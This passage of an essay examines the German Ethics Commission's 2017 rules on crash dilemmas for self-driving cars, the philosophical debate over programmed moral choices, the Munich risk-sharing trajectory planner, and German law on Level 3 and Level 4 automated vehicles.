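The commission said little about why an excuse is hard to generalise, but a court might excuse a driver who acts in terror with only a second or so to decide. A programmer has months to think and is under no comparable distress. A rule to kill one person to save two would also make an unlawful act the standard behaviour of every car with that software.

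The point about unpredictable behaviour is weaker, because a human driver also does not know whether a pedestrian will freeze or jump back. Losinger conceded in the interview published by Bistum Augsburg that a person at the wheel could hardly master such extreme situations. The argument is therefore a reason to treat the human's choice differently in law, even if the same person dies in both cases, but not a reason to expect a better outcome from the human.

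### Children on a hillside road

The Ethics Commission illustrated its objection with the example of a car on a hillside road where several children are playing ahead. A human driver can go over the cliff and die, or continue towards the children and risk killing them. If the car drives itself, the programmer or a self-learning machine has to decide.

A programmer has to judge critical traffic situations in general terms and cannot grasp a particular one intuitively, as a driver might. The commission acknowledged that intuition also has drawbacks, but it was more troubled that the choice would be a "Fremdentscheidung", a decision that someone else makes for the driver, even if most people agreed with it. Taken to its conclusion, this would mean that people no longer determined their own conduct in matters of life and death. If the state prescribed the programming, it would also be prescribing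 the "correct" moral choice.

This reasoning draws on Kant, who held that a rational life is based on the individual's freedom to determine their own moral conduct. The commission concluded that such a development should be viewed critically, but it did not call for a ban.

The example suits the argument because the driver's own life is at stake, and many people would let a person decide whether to sacrifice their own life. If the car had to hit one of two pedestrians, someone else would decide their fate, whether a driver or a programmer. The argument is also weaker for a passenger in a driverless taxi, since passengers in ordinary taxis already leave such decisions to the driver.

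Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics and a member of the commission, discussed a similar case in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with his university, TUM. A car is on a narrow road between a cliff face and a steep drop, and a child appears too close for it to stop. Lütge said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as effectively as possible. But braking is also an instruction written in advance, and the child bears the risk.

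A member of the commission told Automobilwoche, a German trade paper, that nobody could claim complete innocence by letting a random generator choose the victim, because installing the generator would itself be a human decision. The same applies to a rule that the car should always brake and stay in its lane.

The commission's principles also do not clearly settle the hillside case. The commission wrote that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, which supports Lütge's answer. But rule 9 forbids people who help create the risks of traffic, such as the person in the car, from sacrificing those who do not, who arguably include the playing children.

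### What the commission wanted machines to do

Rule 8 is about choosing between harms. It concerns understanding a scene only because a driver who chooses has to foresee what each collision would do to the people involved. The commission did not claim that a machine would brake too late or could never recognise a closed road.

The commission considered some choices between harms suitable for programming. Rule 7 requires systems to accept damage to animals or property, as far as the technology allows, if this prevents injury to people. The members knew that the rule could lead to wider harm. A car that hits a tanker lorry to spare a pedestrian may cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a large city. They adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and they expected it to prevent the most harm in most cases.

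The commission's main answer to dilemmas was to prevent them. Rule 5 lists ways to do this, such as restricting cars to manageable surroundings, improving sensors and brakes, warning people at risk and equipping roads with technology that detects hazards. Cars should also drive defensively, which might prevent the dilemma on the hillside road.

However, the line between dilemmas and ordinary driving is not sharp. Andreas Reschka, an engineer at the Technical University of Braunschweig, argued in the 2016 comments from Science Media Center that most driving decisions have ethical aspects, since an automated car must weigh safety against efficiency, comfort and other values. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist may move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts risk from one person to another even when no crash is imminent. Software distributes risk in this way on every trip, and the commission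 wanted it to favour vulnerable road users.

The commission was also optimistic about machines as drivers, and thought cars that never crash might exist one day. Under rule 2, a licence requires a positive balance of risks, meaning that the system is expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If the balance is positive, rule 3 permits a licence despite technically unavoidable risks. Elsewhere in the report, the commission required automated functions to be statistically safer than human drivers, but left open how much safer they must be for society to accept them.

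The commission went further in Rule 6, writing that introducing more advanced automation "may be socially and ethically mandated" if it can reduce harm. But it considered a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles questionable if that meant subjecting people to the demands of technology, and it did not think that greater safety alone could justify such a duty.

Lütge recalled in the TUM interview that engineers had told the commission driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. He still insisted that people must be able to switch the automation off. The commission defended the right to drive as a matter of freedom, including the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, and did not claim that people drive better. It also cited Bainbridge when discussing the worry that people lose skills they no longer practise.

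Rule 8 is therefore a poor argument for calling a human back to the wheel in an emergency. Rule 17 aims to prevent abrupt handovers, and rule 19 requires the car to reach a safe state without human help. The commission also said drivers need a suitable transition period, and the car must keep control when too little time remains. It wanted the machine to be driving in the last seconds before a crash, when a driver in a thought experiment would weigh one life against another.

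### The technology of 2017 and the claim of principle

The Ethics Commission said in 2017 that no system yet had all the information needed to forecast an accident's consequences reliably, at least not in the way that textbook dilemmas assume. Its members expected AI to develop so fast that their judgements would more likely prove too limited than too far-reaching.

Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, had pointed to the same difficulty in the Science Media Center comments before the commission began its work. He expected a machine in an ethically interesting situation to be very uncertain about the consequences of its options. Ethical rules would then have to work with probabilities, and he asked whether an ethics council could develop such a "fuzzy ethics". A real system might have to compare a 30 per cent chance of killing one person with a 10 per cent chance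 of killing two, whereas the outcomes in a textbook dilemma are certain.

The commission's caution about self-learning systems also reflected the state of the technology. It distinguished them from learning systems, which engineers train during development. Self-learning systems keep changing in use, so two cars of the same model gradually learn different things. The commission wanted to keep them out of safety-critical functions until people could be sufficiently certain that they judged situations correctly. Meanwhile, they could be used to adapt to a driver's personal style, for example.

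By this definition, a large AI model is a learning system if the manufacturer trains it in advance and installs it unchanged in every car. The restriction does not apply to such a model, even if the manufacturer later replaces it with a newly trained version. The commission was worried about cars that change by themselves on the road, not about machine learning in general.

The claim of principle would hold even with better technology. Suppose the car on the hillside road could predict exactly who would die if it steered left or right. Lack of information would no longer be a problem, and unpredictable behaviour would hardly matter. But a programmer would still have decided in advance whether the driver lives, and no court could excuse that decision as the act of a person in distress.

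Neither better sensors nor crash statistics can answer this objection. A fleet that killed far fewer people than human drivers do would satisfy rule 2 and might even make automation a moral duty under rule 6, but it would not establish that anyone may decide for others beforehand who should die. Likewise, a car's misreading of roadworks does not confirm rule 8.

Rule 8 can be read as a warning about immature technology or as a permanent verdict, because the commission put both kinds of reason into one paragraph. The text supports a position in between. The commission called it impossible to program decisions in dilemmas so that they are beyond ethical doubt, but wrote only that legal judgements made in hindsight cannot "readily" become general rules, which leaves lawmakers some room to try.

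### Whether numbers may count

The members disagreed most about whether a car may sacrifice some people to save a larger number. They started from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down hijacked passenger planes. The court held that doing so would treat innocent passengers as mere instruments for saving others. The commission acknowledged that this position was controversial but thought lawmakers should respect it.

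Unlike in the case of the hijacked plane, nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. The commission therefore considered it defensible to program cars to minimise the number of victims, provided this reduces every road user's risk equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the general risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

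The condition that everyone must benefit equally is hard to meet. Suppose a car has to hit either a person walking alone or a pair of people. If the choice is random, each of the three has a 50 per cent risk of being hit, and the car hits 1.5 people on average. A program that minimises the number of victims always hits the person walking alone, so the average falls to one. This lowers the risk from 50 to 33 per cent for somebody who is equally likely to be any of the three, but raises it from 50 to 100 per cent for somebody who always walks alone.

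The vaccination argument also fits poorly with rule 8, in which the commission objected to deciding in general terms before anyone knows the situation. In the vaccination argument, the program is fair precisely because nobody knows the situation yet. Both can be true, since a rule can be fair to everyone in advance and still take a decision away from the person it affects. But the commission did not explain which consideration should prevail when they conflict.

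The report refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It classed every killing or serious injury by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. But manufacturers would not be liable if they had done everything reasonable to make the system safe, just as they are not liable when an airbag kills someone despite careful design.

The position might be different when several people are already in immediate danger and the car can only limit the number of deaths. The members reported that they had not finished discussing this case satisfactorily or reached a consensus on every point, and they recommended further study.

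The member who spoke to Automobilwoche described such a case, in which three children run into a narrow road, one in front of the car's left wing and two in front of its right. He thought a programmer could defend either leaving the steering alone, so that the car hits all three, or steering left to hit only one. He would choose to steer, although he accepted that this meant weighing lives by number. But if two badly injured people were lying in the road, he would not let the car swerve into a third person who had been safe until then.

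Lütge told TUM that the commission concluded after long debate that programming cars to reduce casualties could be justified. He also wanted the severity of injuries to count, so a car should graze several people rather than kill one. Losinger took a stricter view in 2016, saying that the number of lives was no criterion for deciding who may live. He rejected the verdict of roughly 86 per cent of a television drama's viewers, who had acquitted a fighter pilot for shooting down a plane with 164 passengers to save 70,000 people in a stadium.

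Rule 9 accommodates these differences. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

### First reactions and the government's plan

Winner, an engineer, said in Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor* (2017) that the report offered hardly any concrete guidance for programming, and he gave rule 8 as an example. He agreed that nobody can prescribe actions in advance that are correct in every case. He said that only a later review could establish whether algorithms had disadvantaged particular groups of victims, and he supported the proposed investigation agency.

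Raúl Rojas, who led a centre for intelligent systems at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the emphasis on preventing dilemmas because he thought a computer should not weigh whether person A or person B becomes the victim. Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center thought the report provided a very good framework for debate but could not give final answers while the technology was at an early stage.

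The commission's view of dilemmas also had support in the United States. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* called it futile to program an answer to them, even if ethicists could agree on one. It recommended that developers concentrate on avoiding crashes and that an independent or governmental body examine the rare unavoidable deaths.

Grunwald, a member of the commission, later questioned the importance of dilemmas. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, he pointed out in 2018 that driving schools do not prepare learners for such choices, yet society accepts that they receive licences. He expected people to accept automated cars on the same terms. His remark also applies to the "responsible driver" of rule 8, because no driving test checks how a candidate would choose between two lives.

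On 23 August 2017, the federal cabinet adopted a plan to put the report into practice, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017). The published key points were in places firmer than the commission's rules. The commission had written that automation may be ethically mandated, but the summary in Traffic Technology Today called it "ethically necessary" if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers.

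In the plan, the German government promised to keep traffic law under review, develop a catalogue of traffic scenarios for a neutral body and continue research on dilemmas. It also promised that nobody would have to use an automated system. It intended to make the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents legally binding on those who program cars. It listed three: systems must avoid such situations as far as possible, preventing injury to people always comes before preventing damage to property, and nobody may classify people by personal features.

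The government chose principles that a programmer could at least try to follow, and parliament adopted some of them in a 2021 statute. The government left the question of numbers to further research. Neither its summary of the report nor its plan mentioned the responsible driver.

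## Can a choice between harms be programmed? The debate since 2017

In 2021 the German parliament gave programmers rules on unavoidable harm. The commission had doubted such rules because it thought a general instruction written in advance cannot replace a responsible driver's decision. Philosophers had by then debated this reason for years, and some defended a stronger claim than the commission's. Meanwhile, engineers in Munich wrote software that does much of what that claim seemed to rule out.

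### Acting for moral reasons

The stronger claim comes from a debate about weapons. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to weapons that select their own targets, both meant to hold however much the technology improved. John Danaher, who later joined the EU's expert group on driverless cars, explained the first in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). The three philosophers argued that because a machine follows instructions, it can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can write that judgement down as an exhaustive list of principles. They concluded that no machine can judge morally, because nobody can write such a list.

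They relied on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, would eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgement rests on general principles at all. The German commission's rule 8 similarly makes the right decision depend on the details of the situation.

The second objection would hold even if someone completed the list. A machine might do everything morality requires, but not because morality requires it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compared such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but does not care about the reasons for them.

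A machine can get the facts wrong, carry out a sound decision badly, or apply the wrong moral judgement. The three philosophers accepted, however, that it might make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds than a person. Danaher illustrated the difficulty with a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time and a machine without moral reasons that does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to see why anyone in the line of fire should prefer the soldier. The philosophers themselves thought that a large enough gain could outweigh their objection, and they saw the promise of driverless cars in reducing such mistakes.

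Other philosophers dispute whether cars lack moral agency. *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, contrasts two positions. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves hold that a moral agent must act on beliefs about moral reasons, and that cars have no beliefs. Christian List replies that a car can have beliefs in the same sense that a company can. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan weigh the arguments on both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents.

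Robert Sparrow's version of the objection is closer to the commission's. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, he argues that a dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Machines could therefore offer at best a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". Unlike a human driver, software that steers into a cyclist to avoid a child has no life in which that choice could matter to it.

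Schäffner (2024) draws a related distinction in *Unfallalgorithmen*, a German study of crash algorithms. She writes that people decide such dilemmas rather than solve them, by reflecting on the case and choosing the best available answer even though the reasons for the other option still count. She uses "decision" metaphorically for machines, to mean taking in information and selecting a course of action.

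The premise that principles must be written out has become less convincing. Danaher pointed out in 2015 that machine learning lets a system infer principles from many sample cases. Carmakers have since moved towards software that learns to drive from examples, and some newer driving models also produce reasoning in words as they plan a path. Such a model could output the conclusion that a person with a raised palm has closed the road, even if no programmer had foreseen the scene.

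The objection about moral reasons is harder to answer, because a model's written explanation may have no influence on the steering. Engineers could test this by altering the stated reason and checking whether the path changes. If it did, they would know that the explanation affects the driving, but not whether the model understands why a life matters. People would also still have chosen the examples it learned from.

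### Whose decision it is

The makers of a self-driving car are moral agents, even if the car is not. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) argue that people make the important moral decision at the planning stage and the car only carries it out. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers, ethicists and ordinary citizens can all take part in that decision and consider anything they find relevant, whereas a driver in an emergency has to decide quickly and alone.

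The German commission objected to this because strangers would be deciding whether the occupant lives. Careful deliberation improves that decision, but the occupant is still not the one making it.

One remedy would be to let owners choose their car's settings. Nyholm and Smids doubt that this would work, since everyone else would first have to agree to give owners that power, and cars with different priorities would be harder to coordinate. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports survey results in which people want their own car always to save its occupants but want other people's cars to minimise overall harm. A personal setting would therefore give occupants more control, to the disadvantage of pedestrians, who have no setting to change.

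Another remedy is to ask the public. In the Moral Machine experiment, psychologists and behavioural economists showed millions of people cartoon-like pictures of unavoidable crashes and asked whom the car should hit. They argued that ethicists' solutions would be useless if citizens rejected them and refused to use the cars. The philosopher John Harris objected that a society should settle matters of life and death through slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. The results differed between countries, for instance on sparing the young before the old. The German commission had ruled out any such preference, so a survey majority in favour of one would not count in Germany.

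A driver can also answer for a choice in a way that a program cannot. Nyholm and Smids distinguish responsibility for what will happen from responsibility for what has happened, and expect driverless cars to shift responsibility for what has happened from drivers to manufacturers. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, calls for a duty to explain a car's behaviour, fair criteria for blame that prevent both impunity and scapegoating, and compensation that might not depend on anyone's fault.

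These measures would help victims, and a company can probably explain a crash better than a shaken driver can. But a court might excuse the driver in rule 8 because of what he faced at that moment, and nobody at the company was in that position. The law can therefore replace the driver more easily as a source of compensation and explanation than as someone to blame or forgive.

### A driver with one second to act

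Critics of rule 8 can reply that comparing a program with a driver who considers the consequences and then chooses idealises people, because such a driver hardly exists. Nyholm and Smids point out that people react slowly and that a car will not respond in the "panicky and disorganized" way a human might. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that human drivers act mainly by instinct and do not weigh risks. In the takeover experiments, some people steered before they had looked at the traffic.

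This is a strong objection to the idea that a human would choose better, but the commission's position did not depend on that idea. The law may excuse a driver because there was no time to think. If the driver acts on reflex, software introduces a moral decision where there was none before. What used to be a terrible accident then results from a policy, and it is reasonable to ask who approved that policy.

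It may also be reasonable to judge the policy by a different standard than a driver's reaction. Nyholm and Smids mention that minimising the expected number of deaths can seem easier to justify as a plan made in advance than as a way to judge how someone reacted in an emergency. A separate standard would weaken rule 8, because a rule for programmers would no longer have to match how a court judges drivers.

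The objection also has limits. Some drivers have several seconds and do choose, and many more exercise moral judgement earlier, when they slow down near a school. Whether anyone should be able to overrule the software in the last second is a separate question. In 2017, commission member Christoph Lütge insisted that people must be able to switch the automation off. He later qualified this position in *AI4People*, where Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) would allow an override at Level 4 only if it does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, and consider it unnecessary at Level 5.

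### From dilemmas to shares of risk

Since 2017, much of the debate has moved away from the last second before a crash. Crash dilemmas resemble the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Nyholm and Smids argue that the trolley problem is a poor model for programming cars because its outcomes are certain.

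In one hypothetical case, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a driverless car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Hardly anything about the case is certain. The car cannot determine the weight of the truck's load or predict whether its driver will brake half a second before the impact. It can only estimate how slippery the road is, and the man may jump aside. Many people would object to swerving if it were sure to kill him but might accept a 1 per cent risk of his death, and the trolley problem does not help with that judgement.

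Johannes Himmelreich made a related argument in 2018 for studying everyday traffic situations, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. These situations arise constantly, and each involves a small trade-off between safety and mobility. Because a manufacturer installs the same software in every car, a slight weighting toward either one affects a great many people.

The EU's expert group built its advice on this view. It suggested that researchers compare the harm each category of road user suffers with the time that category spends on the road. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share, regulators may require cars to slow down near them or leave them more room, as long as the total harm to other groups does not rise. The group did not regard this as valuing cyclists more highly, since human drivers had helped to create the inequality. It also required every new model and every update,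 not just the fleet on average, to be no more dangerous than conventional driving for any category of road user.

Bonnefon and colleagues treat dilemmas as a "limit case of risk management", partly because it is hard to say where ordinary risk management ends and a dilemma begins. They consider a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car followed their principles throughout the lead-up to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it. They agree with the German commission that letting a car actively choose to hit a specific person may be impermissible. In their view, the outcome should result from how the car has distributed risk all along.

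That standard rewards careful driving, but at the last moment the software still selects one path, and somebody has decided how it compares the risks. In a letter published in *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote that the technology does not determine which value comes first, so the developer must decide.

The trolley problem may still help with that decision. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments. The cases isolate one factor to explain why people judge two similar situations differently, so they need not resemble real traffic. Hübner and White argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that simply minimising harm ignores one such factor, whether a person was already involved in the impending crash or is a bystander who would be drawn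 into it.

### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich implemented risk sharing in working software and published the code. During a drive, the software repeatedly generates a set of possible paths and estimates the risk each would pose to everyone nearby.

The risk to one person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm: R = p × H. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, and the software calculates the probability from the spread of these predictions. Harm is rated from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change the person's speed, which depends on the two parties' masses and speeds and the angle of impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and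 the car's by about 2 km/h.

To convert these changes into the probability of serious injury, the team fitted two curves to American crash data, one for people inside vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. It left out age, sex and property damage, and it did not try to rank death against lifelong disability. Since the danger changes along a path, the software uses the highest value of R each person would face on it.

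It then gives every path a cost:

Risk cost = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁D

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each principle counts.

| Term | Principle | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| B | Keep total risk low | Average of everyone's R |
| E | Share risk equally | Average difference in R between any two people |
| M | Protect the worst-off | Greatest harm H that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
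| D | Hold people responsible | Sum of each person's R multiplied by a share r, from 0 to just under 1 |

The last term reduces the weight of risks to people who helped to cause the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Motorists always carry a small share of responsibility because heavy, fast vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues intended that endangering a responsible person should never improve a path's rating. This requires dividing D by the number of people, as in B. Without that division, in a group of three, a path would rate better the more it endangered a person whose share of responsibility was above one third.

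The software also limits acceptable risk. It may not overtake a cyclist if doing so would exceed the limit and it can stay behind instead. As long as an acceptable path exists, the software also considers comfort and progress towards the destination. If none exists, it considers only risk.

An invented example shows the effect of the weights. A cyclist falls in front of a car that cannot stop in time. The car can brake in its lane, or brake and steer towards the kerb, where a pedestrian is standing. Nobody is at fault, so D is zero, and γ is 3.

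| | Path 1: brake in lane | Path 2: brake and steer |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger, p × H | 10% × 0.1 = 0.01 | 25% × 0.2 = 0.05 |
| Cyclist, p × H | 20% × 0.5 = 0.10 | 10% × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Pedestrian, p × H | 5% × 0.2 = 0.01 | 15% × 0.4 = 0.06 |
| B, average risk | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| E, inequality | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| M, worst harm | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.4³ = 0.064 |
| Cost with weights of ⅓ each | 0.075 | **0.042** |
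| Cost with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | **0.045** | 0.049 |

If the three principles have equal weight, the car steers towards the kerb. It brakes in its lane if total risk counts for more than about 84 per cent and the other two principles share the rest equally.

On the second path, the pedestrian's risk is six times as high as on the first, and the three people's combined risk rises from 0.12 to 0.15. Hübner and White would probably object that the pedestrian had nothing to do with the crash until the car turned. The member of the German commission who spoke to Automobilwoche also rejected letting a car swerve into someone who had been safe. The formula gives less weight to the risk of people who cause danger but has no special protection for bystanders, though a programmer could add it.

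Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own car and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most other values were close to zero. Their planner exposed its own occupants to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but the risks to others were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the occupants' risk rose. Because both planners took risk into account, everyone was safer than under the standard planner.

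The results on harm in the simulated crashes were less conclusive. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the fair and selfish planners, which the team attributed to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in its risk model. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. The experiment is good evidence that software can be designed to shift risk away from vulnerable people, but weaker evidence that fewer of them would be hurt.

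Geisslinger and colleagues left the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk to social consensus. They also acknowledged that software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape a pursuer, although the difference matters for responsibility. Both points fit rule 8 fairly well. The software can compare paths very precisely, but people have to decide beforehand which factors to consider and how much weight to give them, and the sensors may never detect the facts that would change a court's judgment.

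### What section 1e tells the programmer

German law nevertheless prescribes part of the answer. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, from the 2021 law on Level 4 cars, requires such cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal features. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, sections 1d to 1l still governed Level 4 cars in May 2026.

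A programmer can implement the first two requirements. A car must hit the parked van rather than the pedestrian. The last requirement is a prohibition. It rules out preferring the young to the old, but leaves open whether two lives outweigh one, how to compare a small risk to one person with a large risk to another, and whether a bystander deserves special protection. In the example with the fallen cyclist, both sets of weights seem compatible with the prohibition, even though they lead the car to steer in different directions.

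It is also unclear where the prohibition begins. The EU's expert group suggested that cars might slow down and leave more room for young children or wheelchair users, whose movements can be harder to predict. In ordinary driving this is caution, and section 1e applies only when danger to one life or another is unavoidable. But if dilemmas develop out of continuous risk management, as the group believed, a program that treats children differently in ordinary driving will still do so when a dilemma arises. Lawmakers could, for example, allow age or wheelchair use to affect speed and distance but never the choice of whom to endanger.

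Section 1e does not refute rule 8, because the commission itself accepted that some choices between harms can be programmed. Its rule 7 puts people before property, and rule 9 forbids sorting victims by personal features. The statute turns these two principles into law and goes no further than the commission's members had agreed. A manufacturer still has to decide what the car does when it must choose between one life and another, and neither parliament nor the Munich engineers have found a rule for that case that is beyond ethical doubt.

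## German law on Level 3 cars, from 2017 to their withdrawal in 2026

Section 1e applies only to Level 4 cars. Germany's first law on automated driving, from 2017, covers Level 3 cars and has no rule on choosing between harms. Parliament had to decide what a driver who is allowed to look away must still notice, and how much warning the car must give.

### The driver's duties before 2017

Until then, drivers could not lawfully use a Level 3 system as its engineers intended. A project group at the federal road research institute had reached this conclusion in what it believed was the first legal assessment of the subject. In *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung* (Gasser, Arzt et al., 2012), the group sorted systems into partial, high and full automation, roughly SAE Levels 2, 3 and 4, and asked whether a driver could use each kind without breaking traffic rules.

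Those rules required drivers to keep their attention on the traffic and be able to take control at any time. Partial automation was compatible with these duties because the driver supervises the system throughout. At higher levels of automation, a driver who relied completely on the system would breach them, however well it drove.

The group also noted that changing these duties would affect liability. German law presumes that a driver is at fault for a crash unless the driver proves otherwise. Gasser and colleagues doubted that this presumption would still be fair if the law let drivers attend to something else. Manufacturers might be liable for any damage unless another person's misconduct or the driver's own intervention had caused it.

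They expected higher levels of automation to be easier to achieve at low speeds. A slow car is closer to a standstill, its safe state, and its driver will nearly always have time to intervene. Nine years later, the first international rules for Level 3 cars covered speeds of up to 60 km/h.

### What the 2017 amendment changed

The amending act of 16 June 2017 added sections 1a and 1b to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1a permits automated driving as long as the driver uses the function as intended, so nobody may use a motorway system on a country road. In the wording that the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, the car's equipment must be able to:

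1. steer the car and control its speed after the driver has switched it on
2. obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers
3. let the driver override it or switch it off at any time
4. recognise when the driver needs to take the controls
5. tell the driver so with sufficient time in reserve, by a signal the driver can see, hear, feel or otherwise perceive
6. alert the driver to any use that contradicts the system description

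The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these conditions. The function must also comply with international technical rules that apply in Germany, or have special EU approval for new technology.

Under section 1a, whoever switches on the function and uses it to control the car remains the driver, even without touching the wheel. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay receptive enough to take over at any time. The driver must take over without delay if the system requests it. The same duty applies without a request if the driver realises, or obvious circumstances should make the driver realise, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

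In its 2021 evaluation of the law, the federal government explained "without delay" as "without culpable hesitation", which depends on the individual case. It said the amendment was meant to provide legal certainty. A driver who meets the conditions can look away without being accused of negligence, but one who does so with an ordinary assistance system may still be negligent.

### How much warning is enough

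The government's original bill was vaguer about the warning, requiring only that the car request a takeover "rechtzeitig" (in good time). On 10 March 2017 the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, objected that this word and "without delay" were too vague. It wanted the law to allow at least for human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin. The objections and the reply appear in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017).

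The federation of consumer organisations, whose head sat on the ethics commission, asked for much more time. Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband's *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), a statement for a parliamentary hearing, proposed that a request to take over the driving should always count as timely if it came 40 seconds ahead. Shorter notice could be enough in some cases, such as in a multi-storey car park. The federation thought drivers needed 40 seconds to fully grasp the traffic around them again.

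The two proposals differ so widely because only the forty-second one includes time for the driver to understand the situation. Two seconds may be enough to react, although the average participant in takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds just to begin steering or braking. In forty seconds, however, a car at 130 km/h travels more than 1.4 kilometres, much farther than its sensors can detect.

The government agreed to drop "rechtzeitig" and suggested the phrase now in the act, "mit ausreichender Zeitreserve" (with sufficient time in reserve). The phrase still sets no minimum time, which the government expected international rules to supply. The government kept "without delay" because the term already had a settled legal meaning.

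### Which circumstances are obvious

The Bundesrat also asked when a driver must take over without a request. It argued that nobody could say which circumstances were obvious, because the bill left open how attentive the driver had to be. A driver who had to watch the road constantly, it said, should notice that the car had missed a sign and was speeding. One who had to watch only some of the time might miss the sign but should notice sudden snowfall. For a driver allowed to turn away completely, nothing would be obvious until all the car's warning lights were flashing.

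The bill also did not say whether drivers could use their phones. The consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband complained that no sentence in it allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel or do something else. In a survey for the federation, 27 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that drivers could already turn away from the traffic while an "autopilot" was on. Only 39 per cent expected to have to supervise the system in future.

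The government partly agreed and considered recommending a new first paragraph in section 1b. The final act includes such a paragraph, giving drivers the right to turn away. This rules out the strictest of the Bundesrat's three readings, because a person who may look away cannot be expected to read every sign. The duty to stay ready to perceive things seems to rule out the most lenient reading as well, so what drivers must notice lies somewhere between the two. Someone watching a film should probably notice a snowstorm, but it is less clear whether they should notice light rain turning heavy.

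The Bundesrat also proposed requiring drivers to intervene when they recognise, or should recognise, that this is necessary to avert an immediate danger. It pointed out that such a danger can arise on a motorway while the driver is using the system as intended. The government referred to its answer about obvious circumstances, and the act does not contain this requirement.

### Who bears the remaining risk

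More generally, the Bundesrat objected that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver, and it called for a fundamental revision. It argued that the bill, by treating the user as the driver, would in effect always leave that person liable. It also objected that manufacturers could define the intended use of their own systems, even though questions of liability depended on that definition.

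The consumer federation wanted the law to stop treating people as drivers while the system was on. It also insisted that the human must never be the fallback in situations too complex for the system. This goes further than asking for a longer warning. A person who has just looked up from a screen is poorly placed to resolve a situation that is too difficult for software that has been monitoring it all along.

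The German government replied that the clause on the driver only made clear that somebody still had to be present, unlike in autonomous driving. It said the clause did not mean that the driver was always liable and the manufacturer never was. It also did not expect manufacturers to describe their systems more restrictively than the law required, because doing so would lose them sales.

The Bundesrat had asked for manufacturers to be liable even without fault, with stricter liability for more highly automated cars. The government refused, calling the existing rules sufficient, but insisted on doubling the maximum compensation for crashes caused by automated driving. The Bundesrat opposed the increase, arguing that injuries are the same whether a drunk driver or faulty software causes them. It also expected insurance premiums to rise.

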